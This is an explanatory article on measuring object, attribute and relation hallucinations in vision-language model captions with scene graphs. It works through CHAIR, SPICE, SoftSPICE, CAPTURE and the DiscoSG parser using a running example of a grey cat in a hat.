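# Checking image captions with scene graphs: how triples expose object, attribute and relation hallucinations

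## Captions, scene graphs and three kinds of hallucination

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, now write captions many sentences long. They sometimes name objects that are absent, give an object the wrong colour, or say it is on a table when it is underneath. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One way to find them is to break the caption into small claims and compare each claim with a record of what the image contains. Scene graphs are a common format for both the claims and the record.

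### What a scene graph contains

A scene graph G = (O, A, R) records a scene as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. O is the set of objects, such as cat and hat. A is a set of (object, attribute) pairs, such as (hat, white). R is a set of (subject, relation, object) triples, such as (cat, wearing, hat). An item from any of the three sets is called a graph element.

Papers structure scene graphs differently. Agarwal, Mangal and Vipul (2020), in *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs*, store attributes inside each object, so their graph has two parts instead of three. Others omit attributes and give each object a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it in the image. The order inside a triple always matters, because a dog chasing a man is a different scene from a man chasing a dog. Triples also make up knowledge graphs, the networks of facts that search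 engines and databases use, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a scene graph as a knowledge graph extracted from one image.

An image graph, the scene graph of the picture itself, can be built by human annotators. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of 108,249 photographs that more than 33,000 crowd workers annotated over six months. The average image has 21 objects and 18 relations. Each worker drew three boxes on an image and wrote a phrase about each box. The image then went to another worker along with the earlier phrases, until it had 50 phrases. Other workers picked out the objects in each phrase, then the attributes and relations. The researchers used this method because they had found that people who write graphs straight from pictures keep entering easy facts, such as a man wearing a shirt. The final graph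 combines the fragments from all the phrases, with repeated boxes for the same object merged. A Visual Genome graph therefore contains only what workers thought worth describing and omits much that is true of the picture.

Most images have no such annotation, so a model has to predict the graph. Agarwal and colleagues describe the usual steps. A detector proposes regions that probably contain objects. The model then links every object to every other as a candidate relation, refines its estimates using context (a boy and a shirt make "wearing" likely) and chooses a label for each object and relation.

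Context helps models predict relations, but it can also mislead them. *CAGE-SGG* (2026) gives the example of a model predicting that a cup is on a table, because cups and tables often occur together, when a person is holding the cup. Predicted graphs also miss many relations. *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent systems on Visual Genome images by measuring the share of annotated relations that appeared among a system's top 100 guesses for an image. When the systems had to find the objects themselves, the best one recovered 28.5% of the relations. When results were averaged over relation types, so that rare relations counted as much as "on", the best figure was 12.3%. The test was hard because training covered only 35 of the 50 relation types, but even on those 35 the best system recovered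 only 33.1%. When the systems were given the correct object boxes, the best overall figure rose to 69.1%, which suggests that much of the loss comes from locating the objects.

A program can also extract a reference graph from a human-written caption instead of graphing the image, as *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) does.

### The errors, and a cat to show them on

Each part of the graph has its own kind of error. An object hallucination names a thing that is absent, an attribute hallucination gives an object in the picture a property it lacks, and a relation hallucination states a false connection between objects. The annotator instructions for *ZINA* (2025), a project on finding and editing such errors, illustrate all three with an apple. "A red apple" is an object error if the picture shows a book, "a blue apple" is an attribute error if the apple is another colour, and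 "an apple on the table" is a relation error if the apple is elsewhere. The supplement to *ZINA* traces the three-part division to SPICE. *ZINA* adds categories for wrong numbers, misread text in the image and false facts. Numbers fit easily into a scene graph as attributes, but false facts about the world are harder to fit because the picture may not contain evidence against them.

An omission is something visible that the caption leaves out. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) counts omitted objects as object hallucinations, but it is better to treat omissions separately, because a caption is a summary and leaving out a room's curtains does not make it false.

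Patil and colleagues also give two examples of relation errors. One caption has a cat "holding" a hat that it is wearing, and another has a cat "on" a table that it is beneath. To combine both errors in an invented example, suppose a photograph shows a grey cat wearing a white hat under a table, and a model writes, "A grey cat holding a red hat sits on a table beside a cup." The caption graph, meaning the scene graph extracted from the caption being checked, has four objects, two attributes and three triples. The image graph has three objects, two attributes and two triples.

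| Caption graph | Image graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | supported |
| hat | hat | supported |
| table | table | supported |
| cup | none | object hallucination |
| (cat, grey) | (cat, grey) | supported |
| (hat, red) | (hat, white) | attribute hallucination |
| (cat, holding, hat) | (cat, wearing, hat) | relation hallucination |
| (cat, on, table) | (cat, under, table) | relation hallucination |
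| (cat, beside, cup) | none | false because there is no cup |

Even this short list involved choices. It shortens "sits on" to "on", and it puts the cat beside the cup, although the grammar also allows the table to be beside the cup. A parser, the program that turns caption text into a scene graph, has to make the same choices, and a bad choice puts an error in the graph that was not in the caption.

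### CHAIR, which counts absent objects

The early automatic measure of caption hallucination dealt with objects alone. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The count covers only the 80 object categories of COCO, a large set of photographs with labelled objects and several human captions each. A list of synonyms maps words to categories, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions include it. Both are needed because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions often leave out obvious objects.

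COCO has no category for hats, so CHAIR counts three objects in the cat caption. One of them, the cup, is not in the image, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. Deleting "beside a cup" lowers the score to zero, the best possible, even though the caption still gets the hat's colour wrong and puts the cat on the wrong side of the table. CHAIR also ignores omissions.

In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the main test set contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) reports more recent figures for five models' detailed descriptions of COCO images, counting individual mentions instead of whole captions. Of the objects that the captions asserted to be present, 28.2% were absent for the older model LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 5.7% and 8.9% for the four newer models.

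Hsu and colleagues also found that CHAIR can wrongly penalize a caption for mentioning an object without claiming that it is in the picture. This happens with phrases like "a bench for people to sit on", negations ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control"). Depending on the captioning model, CHAIR counted between 46% and 54% of such mentions as hallucinations. Checking triples instead of objects does not remove the problem. A careless parser will turn the bench phrase into (people, sitting on, bench), which will be marked as a hallucination if the picture shows an empty bench.

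### From caption to correction

Checking a caption with scene graphs takes up to four steps.

1. **Extract.** A parser turns the caption into a caption graph.
2. **Align.** The program decides which elements of the two graphs refer to the same thing. For the cat this is trivial. It is harder when the caption has "kitten" and the image graph has "cat", when the picture contains two cats, or when one graph has (cat, wearing, hat) and the other has (hat, on, cat).
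3. **Compare.** Each element of the caption graph either finds support in the image graph or does not. Elements found only in the image graph are omissions.
4. **Repair.** Something rewrites the caption so that the unsupported claims disappear.

Many systems stop after comparing, since a score is all they are meant to produce.

The comparison step mixes two situations that deserve different levels of confidence. The image graph has the cat under the table, which contradicts the caption's "on". The cup is missing from the graph, but nothing in the graph contradicts it. Calling the cup a hallucination assumes that the graph is complete, and graphs rarely are. *ReLIC-SGG* (Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a real cup on a table, annotators may record "on" and leave out "resting on" and "above". An unsupported claim is therefore only a candidate hallucination until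 a person or another program has checked the image again.

The words "completion" and "repair" cause some confusion here, because researchers apply them to three separate operations.

One operation completes the caption graph by adding triples that the text implies but does not state. *DiscoSG* (Lin, Teng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that puts a cat on a mat and, in the next sentence, the mat under a window, which implies that the cat is near the window. In the running example, the cat sits on a table beside a cup, which suggests that the cup is on the table too. Completion would add (cup, on, table), which is another false claim to catch.

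Completing the image graph means adding true triples that the annotators or the predicting model left out, such as (table, above, cat). This changes the evidence but not the caption. Its main benefit is to keep true claims from being marked false only because the graph was incomplete.

Caption editing changes the text itself. A good edit of the example would read "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table." The edit can only be as accurate as the image graph it relies on. If the predicted graph wrongly had the cat holding the hat, the program would leave that error in the caption, and might well add it to a correct one.

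### Precision, recall and F1

Most scores built on scene graphs use the same three quantities. Precision is the share of the caption graph that finds a match in the image graph, or in the reference graph where that takes its place. Recall is the share of the image graph that finds a match in the caption graph. F1 combines them:

Precision = matched elements ÷ elements in the caption graph

Recall = matched elements ÷ elements in the image graph

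F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The cat caption has nine elements, of which four match: cat, hat, table and (cat, grey). The image graph has seven elements. Precision is 4/9, or 0.44, recall is 4/7, or 0.57, and F1 is exactly 0.5.

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025), which scores long captions in this way, expresses the same formulas in terms of errors, with precision as one minus the hallucinated share of the caption's content and recall as one minus the omitted share of the true content. It includes recall, arguing that measures of hallucination alone favour short, confident answers. For example, the caption "A cat" has perfect precision but covers only one of the seven elements, so its F1 is 0.25. "A grey cat under a table" also has perfect precision, and its recall is 4/7, the same as the original caption's. Its F1 is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for the original, entirely because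 it makes no false claims.

The invented cup counts as two wrong elements, the object and the triple attached to it, while the wrong colour counts as only one. But the wrong colour also lowers recall, because the caption doesn't mention "white". These weights may not match how much each error would bother a reader.

### Testing a score against people

To check whether a metric agrees with readers, researchers compare its scores with human judgements of the same captions. If people rate the captions, the comparison is usually a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, uses only the order of the captions. It is the share of caption pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Rohrbach and colleagues took captions by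 five models for 500 images and had three people rate each caption from 1 to 5. CIDEr, a metric based on overlapping words, had a Pearson correlation of 0.282 with the ratings. Adding a term for the absence of hallucinated objects raised it slightly, to 0.321. If people choose between two captions instead of rating them, researchers can use pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the caption people chose, which would be 50% for random guessing.

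People also disagree with each other, which limits what any metric can achieve. On one set of rated captions, Anderson and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.73 between human raters. Ignoring ties, the raters put about 86% of pairs in the same order, so a metric's tau on that set should be compared with 0.73, not 1. For labels such as "hallucinated", the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two annotators agree, but this can overstate their agreement when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two annotators who relabelled 250 object mentions for Hsu and colleagues agreed on 91.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.79, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 61% by chance.

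## SPICE: scoring a caption by the facts it shares with human captions

Older caption metrics count the n-grams (runs of words) that a caption shares with human captions of the same image. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two COCO captions, one about a girl on a tennis court and the other about a giraffe in a field, that n-gram metrics treat as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". But two captions of the same photograph, one about a pot of diced veggies and the other about a pan of chopped vegetables, get a low score because their wording differs. SPICE (Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation) compares facts instead of wording. It parses the caption and the human captions into scene graphs and computes the F1 score between them.

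### From sentences to graphs

The parser first uses a dependency parser to link each word to the word it depends on, such as "grey" to "cat". Three clean-up steps simplify phrases of quantity, replace pronouns with nouns and handle plurals. Nine hand-written rules then extract objects, attributes and relations from the result. One rule turns an adjective attached to a noun into an attribute, so "a young girl" gives the object girl and the pair (girl, young).

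Anderson and colleagues took this parser from work on image retrieval and added a rule that keeps every noun as an object, even a noun with no relations. They also changed it to store numbers as attributes. The original parser turned "three cats" into three separate cats, but SPICE keeps one cat with the attribute "three", so a wrong number counts as one error instead of several.

An image usually has several human captions. SPICE parses each one and uses the union of the graphs as the reference graph, merging objects whose names are synonyms. An element of the caption graph matches an element of the reference graph if their words have the same dictionary form ("cats" and "cat") or are synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. "Sofa" therefore matches "couch", but "kitten" does not match "cat".

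A triple gets credit only if all its parts match. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations like "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve no credit when they join the wrong objects.

The cat caption, "A grey cat holding a red hat sits on a table beside a cup", has no human captions to compare it with, but the image graph can serve as the reference graph. The overall scores are then the same as those calculated earlier, and the same formulas can be applied to each type of element separately.

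| Elements | In caption | In reference | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Attributes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relations | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Every relation in the caption is false, but the correct objects raise the overall score to 0.50. The short but accurate caption "A grey cat" gets only 0.44, so SPICE ranks a caption with five false claims above one with none.

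### Good at ranking systems, weaker on single captions

The best evidence for SPICE comes from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, which had 15 competing systems and collected 255,000 human judgements. One measure was how often people judged a system's caption to be at least as good as a human one. Across the 15 systems and the human captions, SPICE scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with this measure, compared with 0.53 for METEOR, an n-gram metric that also accepts synonyms, and 0.43 for CIDEr. SPICE was also the only metric to rank the human captions first. METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh.

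I'd be wary of reading 0.88 as a measure of how well SPICE finds errors.

There are only 16 data points, so the human captions alone can change the correlation substantially. People also rated how correct the captions were, and the metrics' correlations with those ratings were much closer, at 0.89 for SPICE, 0.86 for METEOR and 0.81 for CIDEr. The gap was wider for ratings of detail, at 0.46 for SPICE and −0.21 for CIDEr, although neither figure was statistically significant. SPICE's lead may come more from rewarding detail than from catching false claims.

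SPICE's lead almost disappears on single captions. Three experts rated each of 5,822 captions in the Flickr 8K collection from 1 to 4. Kendall's tau with their ratings was 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.42 for METEOR, compared with 0.73 between the experts. The test was also coarse, because people had written all the captions and a retrieval program had paired them with images, so a bad caption was usually a good caption of some other photograph. In the PASCAL-50S collection, people chose between two machine-written captions. SPICE's scores matched the majority choice on 68.2% of pairs, compared with 66.8% for METEOR.

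A metric can rank systems well even if it ranks individual captions poorly, because averaging over many images reduces noise. A caption's score depends partly on chance, such as whether the parser makes a mistake or whether any of the human writers mentioned a hat. Suppose one system is better than another by 0.02 on average, and chance typically moves a single score by 0.2. On one image, the better system will score higher only about 53% of the time. Over 1,000 images, if the chance effects are independent, it will have the higher average about 99% of the time.

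Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects all of a system's captions, such as a penalty for unusual wording. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular caption is wrong. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found the same pattern in other machine-written text, where metrics agreed with people reasonably well on averaged scores and less well on individual sentences.

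### Scores for colours, counts and relations

Because SPICE works on separate elements, it can give a score for each kind of fact. Anderson and colleagues used word lists to pick out colours and the numbers from one to ten. These are some of their F1 scores from the COCO challenge:

| Captions | All | Objects | Relations | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.074 | 0.190 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
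| MSR | 0.064 | 0.176 | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| Google | 0.063 | 0.173 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.005 |
| Berkeley LRCN | 0.061 | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| PicSOM | 0.057 | 0.162 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

Scoring colour and counting separately shows differences that a single overall score would hide. The MSR system, which had detectors trained for nouns, verbs and adjectives, scored higher than the human captions on colour. On counting, it reached only about a third of the human score, and the other systems did worse.

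The relation scores are harder to interpret. Berkeley's system and the human captions both score only 0.023. The scores are probably this low because two people describing the same photograph rarely pick the same relation and put it in the same words, so the tie is weak evidence that the system described relations as well as people did.

All these numbers are low, including the human ones, largely because the challenge images had 40 reference captions each. F1 equals 2m ÷ (a + b), where m is the number of matches, a the number of elements in the caption and b the number in the reference graph. If 40 captions yield 150 reference elements, a caption with seven elements, all correct, scores 14/157, or 0.089. Adding an invented object lowers the score only to 14/158, which still rounds to 0.089. Adding a true object that the references mention raises it to 16/158, or 0.101. A captioning system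 can therefore gain by guessing when the reference graph is large. Precision is a better guide to hallucination here, since the invented object lowers it from 1 to 0.875.

A good caption can get a low score even with five references. González-Chávez and colleagues scored an accurate sentence about a baseball player swinging a bat and got 0.22. The best captioning systems of the time averaged about 0.25, so a score is informative only when compared with other scores.

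### What SPICE cannot see

SPICE compares a caption only with the reference captions, not with the image. Anderson and colleagues describe caption evaluation as "a purely linguistic task". Suppose two people describe the cat photograph as "A grey cat under a table" and "A cat wearing a hat". Their combined graph has six elements, none of which is the hat's colour. The correct caption "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table" has seven elements, of which six match, and scores 0.92. Changing "white" to "red" leaves the score unchanged, because SPICE penalises a true detail missing from the references as much as a hallucinated one.

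More references would help with this, but they would also enlarge the reference graph, which weakens the penalty for false claims. Anderson and colleagues note that SPICE could in principle compare captions with annotated image graphs instead, but they left this to future work.

Merging objects of the same kind causes another problem. If a photograph shows a grey cat wearing a hat and a black cat under a table, a caption that swaps the two colours gets a perfect score, because it produces the same graph as a correct caption. Both graphs contain a single cat that is grey, black, wearing a hat and under a table. *CapProbe* (2026), a project on evaluating detailed captions, criticizes SPICE for matching objects, attributes and relations in isolation, which breaks the links between them. This criticism is fair when an image has two cats but too harsh when it has one, since SPICE does keep "grey"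 attached to "cat".

The size of the penalty also depends on which word is wrong. In the correct cat caption, writing "dog" for "cat" makes four of the seven elements wrong, while writing "red" for "white" makes only one wrong. Since SPICE gives no credit for a partly correct element, a few wrong words can leave most of a graph unmatched. González-Chávez and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the words in human captions with random ones and found that SPICE gave many of the damaged captions very low scores.

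Grammar doesn't affect the score as long as the parser can still extract the facts. Anderson and colleagues accepted this to keep the metric simple, and suggested adding a separate measure of fluency when captions might be badly formed.

### SoftSPICE: matching by similarity

SPICE is still in use, and *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) lists it as a measure of semantic quality. Its successors are mostly designed to relax the matching, so that "kitten" can earn partial credit as a match for "cat".

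Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *FACTUAL*, introduced SoftSPICE along with a learned parser. SoftSPICE uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures this, with 1 meaning the same direction. SoftSPICE finds the most similar reference element for each caption element and averages the results:

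SoftSPICE = (1 ÷ number of caption elements) × sum of each element's highest cosine similarity

On Flickr 8K, switching from SPICE to SoftSPICE raised Kendall's tau from 0.45 to 0.52 with the old parser and from 0.45 to 0.53 with the new one, so the gain came mainly from the matching, not the parser.

Li and colleagues also tested hallucination more directly, using the FOIL collection, which pairs 32,000 true captions with copies in which one word is wrong. With the new parser and one reference caption, SPICE picked the true caption 76.7% of the time and SoftSPICE 85.7%. Under exact matching, about a third of the pairs tied, which can happen when the reference mentions neither the right word nor the wrong one. Similarity can break such a tie because the right word is often closer in meaning to something in the reference.

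However, the formula doesn't measure recall, so "A cat" gets a perfect SoftSPICE score as long as a reference mentions a cat. Lin and colleagues use a two-way version, Bi-SoftSPICE, which also matches each reference element to its closest caption element and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores.

### CAPTURE: the same idea for long captions

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption*, designed CAPTURE for captions of a hundred words or more. It uses the parser from *FACTUAL*, which was trained on short captions and did badly on long ones. CAPTURE therefore splits the caption into sentences, parses each one and merges the graphs, removing duplicates. It also discards any object whose name does not appear in the caption, because the parser sometimes adds spurious objects when a pronoun refers to an earlier sentence.

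A list of stop words then removes nouns that do not name visible things, such as "moment" and "background". To build it, Dong and colleagues looked for nouns that the parser extracted but a large language model did not, and had people judge the most frequent ones. On a test set of 100 images, the filter removed 28% of the object phrases.

Matching has three stages. CAPTURE pairs identical elements first, then synonyms, and each of these matches counts as 1. Whatever remains goes to Sentence-BERT for soft matching, which gives partial credit according to the closest remaining element on the other side. The final score is a weighted average of the three F1 scores:

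CAPTURE = (5 × object F1 + 5 × attribute F1 + 2 × relation F1) ÷ 12

On exact matches alone, the cat caption scores 0.57, compared with 0.50 under SPICE, because its false relations now carry less weight. Soft matching raises the score further by giving partial credit for "red" against "white" and for "holding" against "wearing". The cup gets no credit because the three objects in the reference already have exact matches. A caption with every object and attribute right and every relation wrong will score at least 10/12, or 0.83.

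Dong and colleagues had experts rate three captions for each of the 100 images. Kendall's tau with these ratings, computed within each image and then averaged, was 0.61 for CAPTURE and 0.38 for SPICE. But the experts were told to rate captions by the precision and recall of objects, attributes and relations, which is what CAPTURE measures. On a larger set of 4,870 images, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings by comparing texts without seeing the images, CAPTURE scored only slightly higher than SPICE, 0.57 to 0.56. *Painting with Words* (2025) reported correlations of 0.28 to 0.35 between CAPTURE and human judgements.

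Like SPICE, CAPTURE depends on reference captions. In *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to score LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of 500 images. The model scored 50.7 on the set with detailed references and 44.8 on the set with shorter ones. Its object precision was 81% on both sets when measured against object lists that GPT-4o had extended and people had checked. They conclude that CAPTURE penalizes true details missing from short references. They also note that CAPTURE matches attributes without checking which object they belong to, so a white hat in the caption can get credit for a white table in the reference.

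CAPTURE still doesn't measure fluency either, and *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) shows how much that can matter. The researchers prevented the captioning model PaliGemma from producing the marker that ends a caption, which forced it to keep writing. Its average caption grew from 10 words to 32. Its CAPTURE score on one collection rose from 31.0 to 40.0, but GPT-4's rating of the captions' coherence fell from 3.57 to 1.37 out of 5.

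### Left of, right of

Soft matching works worst when a small change of wording reverses the meaning. If the reference is "A grey cat to the right of a white cup" and the caption puts the cat to the left, both graphs have two objects, two attributes and one triple, and only the triple differs. SPICE matches four of the five items and scores the caption 0.80.

Under soft matching, the score depends on the similarity s between "cat left of cup" and "cat right of cup". SoftSPICE gives (4 + s)/5 and CAPTURE gives (10 + 2s)/12. The value of s depends on the embedding model but is likely to be high, because the phrases differ by one word and "left" and "right" appear in similar contexts. If s were 0.9, both metrics would give the caption 0.98. Neither metric has a similarity threshold below which a match counts as zero.

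While soft matching barely penalizes the false claim, exact matching treats a true restatement as an error. The triple (cup, left of, cat) is another way of stating what the reference says, but SPICE rejects it and again gives 0.80.

This may partly explain why relations contribute so little to CAPTURE. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the score, the average agreement within images fell only from 0.593 to 0.582. Readers may care less about relations, or the matching may measure them too badly to help much. Relation scores do look generous under CAPTURE. *CoRe* (2026), which uses CAPTURE to evaluate a new model, reports an F1 of 39.2 for relations and 48.0 for objects. In the COCO challenge, SPICE's relation scores were only about a tenth of its object scores. The captions and references were different, so soft matching can explain only part of the difference.

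Zhang and colleagues replaced triple matching with questions when evaluating relations. For each image, GPT-4o wrote five questions about how objects related to each other, and people checked them. A language model then answered the questions using only the caption. It answered 9.2% correctly from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, which had scored 50.7 on CAPTURE. A wrong answer can result from a caption that omits the relation or one that describes it falsely, so the figure mixes omissions with hallucinations.

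## DiscoSG: extracting triples from captions of many sentences

Every metric in the previous section depends on a parser, and a metric cannot penalize a false claim that its parser misses. SPICE's parser uses hand-written rules that suit captions of one short sentence. Vision-language models now often write captions of nine or ten sentences, which may refer to a cat as "the animal" and then as "it". FACTUAL replaced the rules with a trained language model for single sentences, and DiscoSG did the same for whole descriptions.

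### FACTUAL: one way to write each claim

Li and colleagues first examined the training data. They judged only 37% of 100 scene graphs from Visual Genome complete and 29% correct. They defined a complete graph as one that contains everything the caption and the image have in common, and a correct graph as one that gets that shared content right. They judged 49% of the graphs from SPICE's parser complete and 57% correct, but found some odd mistakes. For a caption about tennis balls resting on a racket, the parser made "rest" an attribute of the racket. Parsers of this type also treat "without a shirt" as a mention of a shirt, which turns a true statement that an object is missing into a false claim that it is present.

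The graphs were also inconsistent. The same fact could appear as (player, hold, racket) or (racket, held by, player). One annotator would treat a "stone wall" as a single object, while another would treat it as a wall with the attribute "stone". Exact matching counts such differences as errors.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues designed an intermediate format, FACTUAL-MR, in which every claim takes one of two forms:

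{object, attribute}

{quantity, subject, verb, preposition, quantity, object}

Annotators chose from about 400 verbs and 100 prepositions, whereas Visual Genome has more than 36,000 different relations. They used the active voice where they could, so "cup covered with a blanket" became (blanket, cover, cup). A number distinguishes things with the same name, so "men watch men" became (men, watch, men:1). For "sits on a table" in the cat caption, annotators would choose the verb "sit" and the preposition "on", which a program then joins into the triple (cat, sit on, table).

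Annotators rewrote the graphs of 40,369 Visual Genome captions in this format. The researchers then trained T5, a language model that converts one text into another, to produce graphs like these. Three students judged 92% of the new parser's graphs complete and 93% correct.

The parser already did worse on longer captions. On randomly chosen captions, about 80% of its graphs matched the annotators' exactly. When the researchers trained it on shorter captions and tested it on captions of more than ten words, only about 40% did. Li and colleagues also warned that Visual Genome captions are mostly short and simple, so the parser might not work well on more complex sentences.

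### What goes wrong between sentences

CAPTURE merges the graphs of separate sentences and treats objects with the same name as one object. Lin and colleagues describe four kinds of error this causes. The examples here are variations on the cat caption.

| Problem | Text | Merged graph | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | "A cat sits on a table. The animal is holding a hat." | (cat, on, table), (animal, holding, hat) | one cat has become two objects |
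| Long-range relation | "A cat sits on a table. Nearby is a cup." | (cat, on, table), cup | (cup, near, cat) is missing |
| Implied relation | "A cat sits on a table. The table is under a window." | (cat, on, table), (table, under, window) | (cat, near, window) is missing |
| Incoherent graph | "A cat is asleep. Another cat is holding a hat." | (cat, asleep), (cat, holding, hat) | one cat is asleep and holding a hat |

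Merging by name therefore creates two nodes for one cat when the caption also calls it "the animal", and it merges two different cats when both are called "cat". The extra node can also cause a false alarm, because a program that finds no match for "animal" in the image graph may report it as an invented object.

### Drafting a graph, then editing it

Lin and colleagues needed graphs of long descriptions to train a better parser. They had two expert annotators produce graphs for 400 descriptions written by GPT-4, working from machine-made drafts. The drafts came first from the FACTUAL parser and later from GPT-4o fine-tuned on the finished graphs, which cut the time per description from about 30 minutes to 10. A fine-tuned GPT-4o then wrote graphs for another 8,430 descriptions without human editing.

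The 400 descriptions average 181 words and 20 triples. FACTUAL's captions average six words and fewer than two triples.

The parser, DiscoSG-Refiner, works in the same way as the annotators, by correcting a draft.

1. **Draft.** The FACTUAL parser processes each sentence, and a program merges the results. About a third of the triples in this draft need to go.
2. **Mark deletions.** The editing model is a T5 with two parts, an encoder that processes text and a decoder that writes it. The encoder takes the full description and the current graph, and labels each triple "keep" or "delete".
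3. **Write insertions.** The decoder writes the triples that it predicts are missing. A program discards any that are malformed.
4. **Update.** The program applies the deletions and then the insertions:

new graph = (old graph − deleted triples) ∪ inserted triples

The editing steps run twice by default. In the coreference example, the encoder should delete (animal, holding, hat) and the decoder should insert (cat, holding, hat). The new triple is still false, since the cat in the photograph is wearing the hat, but the caption graph should contain it so that the comparison step can detect the error.

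Separating the two jobs keeps the decoder's output short. Lin and colleagues trained the editor on the differences between draft and finished graphs, and on finished graphs they had damaged by randomly adding or removing triples.

DiscoSG gives the example of a ferry terminal description that mentions "a group of people" on a pier and later "the individuals", who carry backpacks. The draft has 28 items, including filler such as (narrative, is, everyday). The Refiner removes nine and adds two, leaving 21. The result is tidier, but "people" and "individuals" are still separate objects, so the coreference error remains.

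One of the two additions is (buildings, near, ferry terminal), although the description puts the buildings "in the distance". This is an example of caption graph completion, which is risky when the aim is to check a caption. If the inference is wrong, the program counts an error against the caption for a relation that isn't in it. Even a correct inference may have no match in the image's annotations, because annotators rarely record that a cat on a table is also near the window.

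### How accurate are the graphs?

Lin and colleagues compared parsers on 100 expert-annotated graphs. They used SPICE's F1 to measure exact matches and Bi-SoftSPICE to measure similarity. In a second test, they trained the parsers on the simpler graphs and tested them on the 100 with the most triples. All scores are out of 100.

| Parser | Exact F1 | Soft score | Exact F1, densest graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
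| Stanford rules, merged | 17.0 | 81.5 | 19.5 |
| FACTUAL, merged | 49.4 | 90.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, shown three examples | 53.2 | 91.7 | 52.5 |
| Refiner-large | 66.2 | 94.7 | 67.3 |
| T5-large, whole graph at once | 69.4 | 95.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
| T5-xl, whole graph at once | 76.8 | 96.8 | 66.0 |

The Refiner's main advantage is that it holds up on dense graphs, whereas T5-large loses 16 points. It is also cheap to run, taking 0.7 seconds per description compared with 37 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. But T5-xl, which has three billion parameters and writes the whole graph in one go, is faster still. It beats Refiner-large by more than ten points on the ordinary test and nearly equals it on the dense one. (An earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper gave T5-xl only 61.1 on the ordinary test.)

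The Stanford parser, the rule-based system that SPICE adapted, scores 17.0 for exact matches and 81.5 for similarity. The similarity score is much higher because, among 20 triples about the same scene, there is nearly always a similar one. Even the least accurate parser in the table scores above 80, so a similarity score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the triples are right.

Exact matching has the opposite fault of penalising differences in wording. It probably also favours FACTUAL and GPT-4o, since the expert graphs began as their drafts. Parsers can score much higher when people check the triples. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) checks another parser on 50 model responses. Of the parser's 231 triples, 210 agreed with human annotation, and it missed 29, for an F1 of 0.89. But the task was easier, since those responses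 yielded fewer than five triples each on average.

Lin and colleagues also disabled parts of the Refiner to see what each contributes. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the SPICE scores computed from each version's graphs and GPT-4o's ratings of captions in DetailCaps. DetailCaps is the larger of the two sets on which Dong and colleagues tested CAPTURE.

| Version | Exact F1 | Tau on DetailCaps |
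|---|---|---|
| Draft without editing | 49.4 | 0.407 |
| Deletion only | 48.9 | 0.419 |
| Insertion only | 53.4 | 0.421 |
| One decoder for both edits | 51.9 | 0.417 |
| One round of both | 63.5 | 0.421 |
| Two rounds (the default) | 66.2 | 0.422 |
| Three rounds | 66.7 | 0.423 |

With deletion alone, F1 is slightly lower than the draft graph's, perhaps because the encoder deletes badly worded triples that the decoder would normally rewrite. Both kinds of edit are necessary for an accurate graph.

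Deletion alone brings most of the improvement in caption scoring on DetailCaps. The full Refiner raises F1 by another 17 points, but this adds only 0.003 to tau. With the other two metrics, its gains over the draft are also small, from 0.388 to 0.403 for Bi-SoftSPICE and from 0.396 to 0.408 for CAPTURE.

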